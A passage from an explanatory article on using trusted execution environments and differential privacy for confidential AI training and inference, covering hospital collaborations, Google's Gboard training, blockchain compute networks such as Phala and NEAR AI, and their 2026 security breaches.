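3. A CVM with a GPU starts the program. Each party verifies the attestation reports itself.
4. If the reports match, each party releases its key to the program, as a model owner does with its weights.
5. The program decrypts everything, trains the model and keeps all intermediate results inside the TEE.
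6. It encrypts the finished model for the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Step 4 gives every party a veto, because the program needs all four keys. Bad data is harder to control, because nobody can look at the other hospitals' scans. The program itself has to check for mislabelled scans, for instance by measuring whether each hospital's data improves the model's score on a shared test.

If every hospital receives the weights, each can run the model on its own, but the developer can no longer keep them secret, and anyone with a copy can search it for traces of patient data. Alternatively, the training program can encrypt the model for a second attested program that only answers queries. That protects the weights better, but the hospitals depend on whoever runs the service.

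### What the finished model can reveal

A TEE hides the training, but a model can memorise its training data and still contain it after leaving the TEE. A language model trained on doctors' notes might complete a rare patient's note from its opening words. Even a model that only labels scans may be more confident about scans it has seen before, which can reveal that someone was a patient.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. The training program works out how each patient's data would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total:

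noisy average = (sum of limited changes + noise) / number of patients

If the noise is typically five times the largest change one patient can make to the total, it moves an average over 6,500 patients by about 0.0008 of that change, and an average over 100 patients by 0.05. The noise therefore reduces accuracy only a little in a very large group, but a lot with a rare disease, where hospitals have the most reason to pool their records. A patient who attended two of the hospitals gets a weaker privacy guarantee unless the program can match the records.

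The program can also test the model before releasing it: the hospitals could plant invented records in the data, and the program could withhold any model that reproduces them. This test is easier than differential privacy, but it finds only the leaks it tests for.

### Federated learning without a TEE

Hospitals can already train models together without moving their records. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* describes the usual method, federated learning. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on local records and returns the updated weights. The server combines the updates and starts another round.

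The method works at scale. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* reports a brain tumour model trained on data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* reports a smaller study, in which a model trained across two centres performed about as well as one trained on their pooled records, and better than models trained at a single centre.

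So privacy is a better reason than accuracy to add a TEE, because whoever runs the server can examine each hospital's update, and updates can reveal training examples. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, a study of heart scans from eight German university hospitals, describes encrypted connections, passwords and a list of permitted addresses. These keep outsiders away from the server at Heidelberg University but don't stop the people who run it from examining the updates.

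Hiding the individual updates from the server doesn't fully solve the problem either. If three hospitals count equally and the server sends back the average update *u*, two of them can pool their own updates, *a* and *b*, and calculate the third:

c = 3u − a − b

Such collusion is harder with more participants. But Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential Federated Computations* that cryptographic methods for hiding updates scale poorly and are vulnerable to a single attacker posing as many participants. They also note that without a trusted server, each device has to add excessive noise to get differential privacy.

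Training inside a TEE keeps both the updates and the intermediate averages hidden, but the hospitals have to upload their records, so more of their data is exposed if the TEE fails. They could instead train locally and use a TEE only to combine the updates, as Meta has done with SGX for models trained on phones.

### Google's keyboard models

Google now trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in TEEs that use SEV-SNP and TDX. It had earlier used TEEs to find new words that people type, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the training system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

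Each phone encrypts its training data with a key from a key service that also runs in TEEs. The phone attaches a policy containing the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that may run it. It uploads the data only if this policy is in a public log, so outsiders can read the program and check how it adds noise. The key service gives decryption keys only to the listed software.

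| | Old federated system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million in about six days |
| Most rounds that one phone's data joined, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Noise needed for the same privacy, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy budget of the English model | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time, English model | Two months | Three weeks |

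Most of the privacy gain comes from scheduling. Training the English model took 5,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, or 32.5 million uses in total. Google already had 11.8 million uploads when training began, so it could spread those uses evenly and use no upload more than three times. The old system had to take whichever phones were free, and some took part far more often than others.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Its privacy budget was a third the size, but that sounds better than it is. The budget, ρ, converts to the more familiar ε by a standard formula:

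ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Here δ is a small allowance for failure. With δ at one in a million, ε falls from about 6.6 to 3.7. In the worst case, one phone's data could still make a given result about 40 times as likely, down from about 730 times.

Restarting a failed run could also weaken the guarantee. If the program released the same round's model repeatedly, each time with fresh noise, the operator could average the copies and cancel much of the noise. The key service therefore records the latest release. If a program that publishes every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

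Daly and colleagues have trained models with up to ten million weights, on as few as 14 machines and without GPUs. Even the smallest Llama 2 is about 700 times larger. An attacker could also gain more from their system than from earlier ones, because phones now upload the training data itself instead of only gradients. Google owns the servers that decrypt this data, so an interposer attack by Google could expose what people typed. The keys expire, after 30 days in one example, which limits how much old data a later attack could recover, but the key service enforces expiry only on a best-effort basis.

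### Compute networks built on blockchains

Phala and NEAR AI both come from the blockchain industry, which builds shared ledgers that many computers maintain so that no single company can rewrite them. Phala started in 2019, built what it calls the largest decentralised TEE network, and turned towards business customers in 2025. NEAR AI launched its cloud in December 2025 and describes it as a step towards decentralised machine learning.

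Decentralised networks mainly sell private inference, with attestation checks and encrypted prompts like those of the consumer services. *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* describes the most extreme example, a public trial in which Eigen Labs sends prompts to idle Macs and pays their owners. The company advertises prices about 50% below those of typical providers.

The networks also use TEEs to prove which model answered. An owner who is paid per token has a reason to substitute a cheaper model. For example, compressing a 70-billion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to four lets it run on one H100 instead of two. Checking a hash of the weights inside the TEE prevents this, and the program can also sign each answer with a key that exists only inside the TEE.

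A more unusual use of TEEs is running AI agents that control money. Such an agent needs a cryptographic key, and normally its creator keeps a copy. Inside a TEE, the agent can generate the key itself. In October 2024, Nous Research and Flashbots used this method to give an agent called tee_hee_he sole control of an X account and an Ethereum wallet. The arrangement fails if the creator can install a new version of the program that reveals the key. A blockchain can hold the list of approved versions and enforce a waiting period before a new one takes effect, so that users have time to withdraw their money. Someone might still persuade the agent to give the money away.

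Public figures suggest modest use. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day before November 2026. That was at most 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic. Phala's *Private Inference* lists only 12 million tokens a day for OODA AI, a customer that offers decentralised GPUs. NEAR AI says its partners' platforms serve over 100 million people, but that figure counts all those platforms' users, whether or not they use NEAR AI.

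### Breaches in 2026

The breaches these companies reported in 2026 came through software. In the first, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management interface to add a start-up script to customers' CVMs. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says the script may have read customers' secrets after the CVMs decrypted them. Phala fixed the flaw about 17 hours after the first confirmed activity and later reported undoing the changes. The attack didn't affect CVMs whose key management ran on a blockchain.

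In November, an attacker ran code inside one of NEAR AI's TEEs. The inference program SGLang has a function for updating weights that can also run code hidden in the data it receives. Miller reports that NEAR AI had not set the administrator password for this function, and that a flaw in the company's proxy let an outside request reach it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker could have seen confidential requests on that server. The attacker also took account details of about 100 users and data from 18 agents, which ran on an older system without a TEE. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

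Attestation couldn't have exposed the flaw, because the approved software was itself vulnerable. But the software's configuration was public, and outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, though they missed the two flaws that made it exploitable.

Phala's second breach became known that same month. The security company Dragos had sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake Amazon credentials, and watched for anyone who used them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of leaking data. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, but did not name them. Miller believes Phala was one of them. He found that the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. OpenRouter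 has sent Phala no traffic since 11 November.

An independent scoreboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, had already given Phala's models its lowest rating because of a debugging path. It rated NEAR AI higher, partly because NEAR AI recorded software changes on a blockchain, but that record didn't prevent the SGLang attack. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, from 2025. Volunteers do much of the checking. Four of their reviews, including Miller's, missed a flaw in the reseller Venice that could let its staff read encrypted answers.

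### When the operator owns the machine

Better passwords and audits could have prevented most of these breaches, but they wouldn't stop an owner with an interposer. A technician who attacks a server in a large cloud has to get past guards and colleagues, and risks dismissal or prosecution. On an open network, the attacker may own the machine and can work on it at home. The BuilderNet demonstration showed how such an owner could profit by trading ahead of users. There are no confirmed thefts of this kind from Phala or NEAR AI, but an owner who copied prompts through the memory bus might leave no trace.

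Some blockchain networks require owners to put down a deposit, which they lose if someone catches them cheating. Ignoring lost future income, cheating pays when:

gain > chance of detection × deposit

If an owner could make $1,000 from stolen prompts and had a 1% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000. Deposits work better against owners who swap models, because the network can send the same prompt to another machine and compare the answers. But an owner with a stolen attestation key could register many fictitious machines, so the second machine might belong to the same owner.

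Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the TEE as evidence that a particular model produced an answer, without requiring trust in a chip. They remain very slow for large models. They also don't hide the prompt from the owner of the machine that creates the proof, because that machine normally has to read it.

NEAR AI (2026) says that in most deployments the operator checks its own attestation, and it has added Intel's verification service as an independent verifier. This makes it harder for NEAR AI to approve a bad machine, but Intel's service could still accept a report signed with a stolen Intel key until Intel revoked the key.

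Restricting the network to known data centres, as Flashbots hopes to do for BuilderNet, addresses the physical threat more directly, but somebody has to inspect the buildings and keep the list of approved machines accurate. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek (2025) proposes automating part of this work. His design ties a CVM's attestation report to evidence from the server's TPM, so that an owner can't pair a report from a machine in a workshop with TPM evidence from a genuine data centre. He tested it on Google Cloud servers with TDX and proved that it withstands malicious host software.

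Measuring how quickly a server replies locates it much less precisely. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a server that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Such a reply can show that the server is not on another continent, but not that it is in the data centre rather than in a garage across the street.

Proof of location suits a network whose users worry about anonymous machine owners but trust the physical security of a cloud company's data centres. Their position is then much like that of the hospital with its rented server, and the network can no longer let just anyone contribute a machine.
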